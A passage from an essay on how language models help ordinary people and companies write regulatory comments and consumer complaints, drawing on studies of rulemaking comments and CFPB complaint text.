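Help with wording could matter in rulemaking because of how agencies read comments. Spangher and colleagues cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory that well-funded groups dominate the process by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies have to address. The researchers' data fit this theory. Law firms commented mainly on legal issues and industry mainly on costs, while individuals' concerns were much more varied. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals had technical content, so some people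 already write such comments without a lobbyist.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer the public an AI tool with each proposed rule. The tool would explain the proposal, find the parts of the record relevant to a person's concerns and help her express them in terms the agency must address. It would have suited Ray, as long as it kept his account of the night outside Toledo in the comment.

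The best evidence that ordinary people use models in this way comes from complaints about banks and lenders. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. They estimated statistically how much of the text as a whole a model had written or substantially changed, without judging individual complaints. The estimate was about 18 per cent by August 2024. For complaints written before ChatGPT's release, the method wrongly attributed about 1.5 per cent of the text to a model.

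Language model use was slightly higher in areas with fewer university graduates, at 19.9 per cent compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere, and the gap persisted within highly urban areas. Liang and colleagues suggest that models may help to equalise access to consumer advocacy. But use was much lower in less urban areas, at 10.9 per cent compared with 18.2 per cent in highly urban ones.

These figures describe areas rather than individuals, so the people using models in less educated areas could be the graduates who live there. Some complaints may also come from businesses that write them for customers. A complaint about a bank charge is easier to write than a comment on a regulation, because the person making it already knows what happened and what she wants. Liang and colleagues did not test whether AI-assisted complaints got better results.

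Companies were using models at least as much. AI-assisted text reached about 24 per cent of the total on one of the corporate press release services that Liang and colleagues studied. Cheap drafting therefore helps both sides, but a company still has more money for advertising, data and lobbyists.

The advantage may be greatest for a small group that already has members. A tenants' association with 300 members doesn't need to advertise for supporters. It could draft a different starting letter for each member for about a dollar in total, let them add their own experiences, and organise the campaign with a $34 subscription. If it also wanted to reach 20,000 strangers, it would face the same recruitment costs as everyone else.
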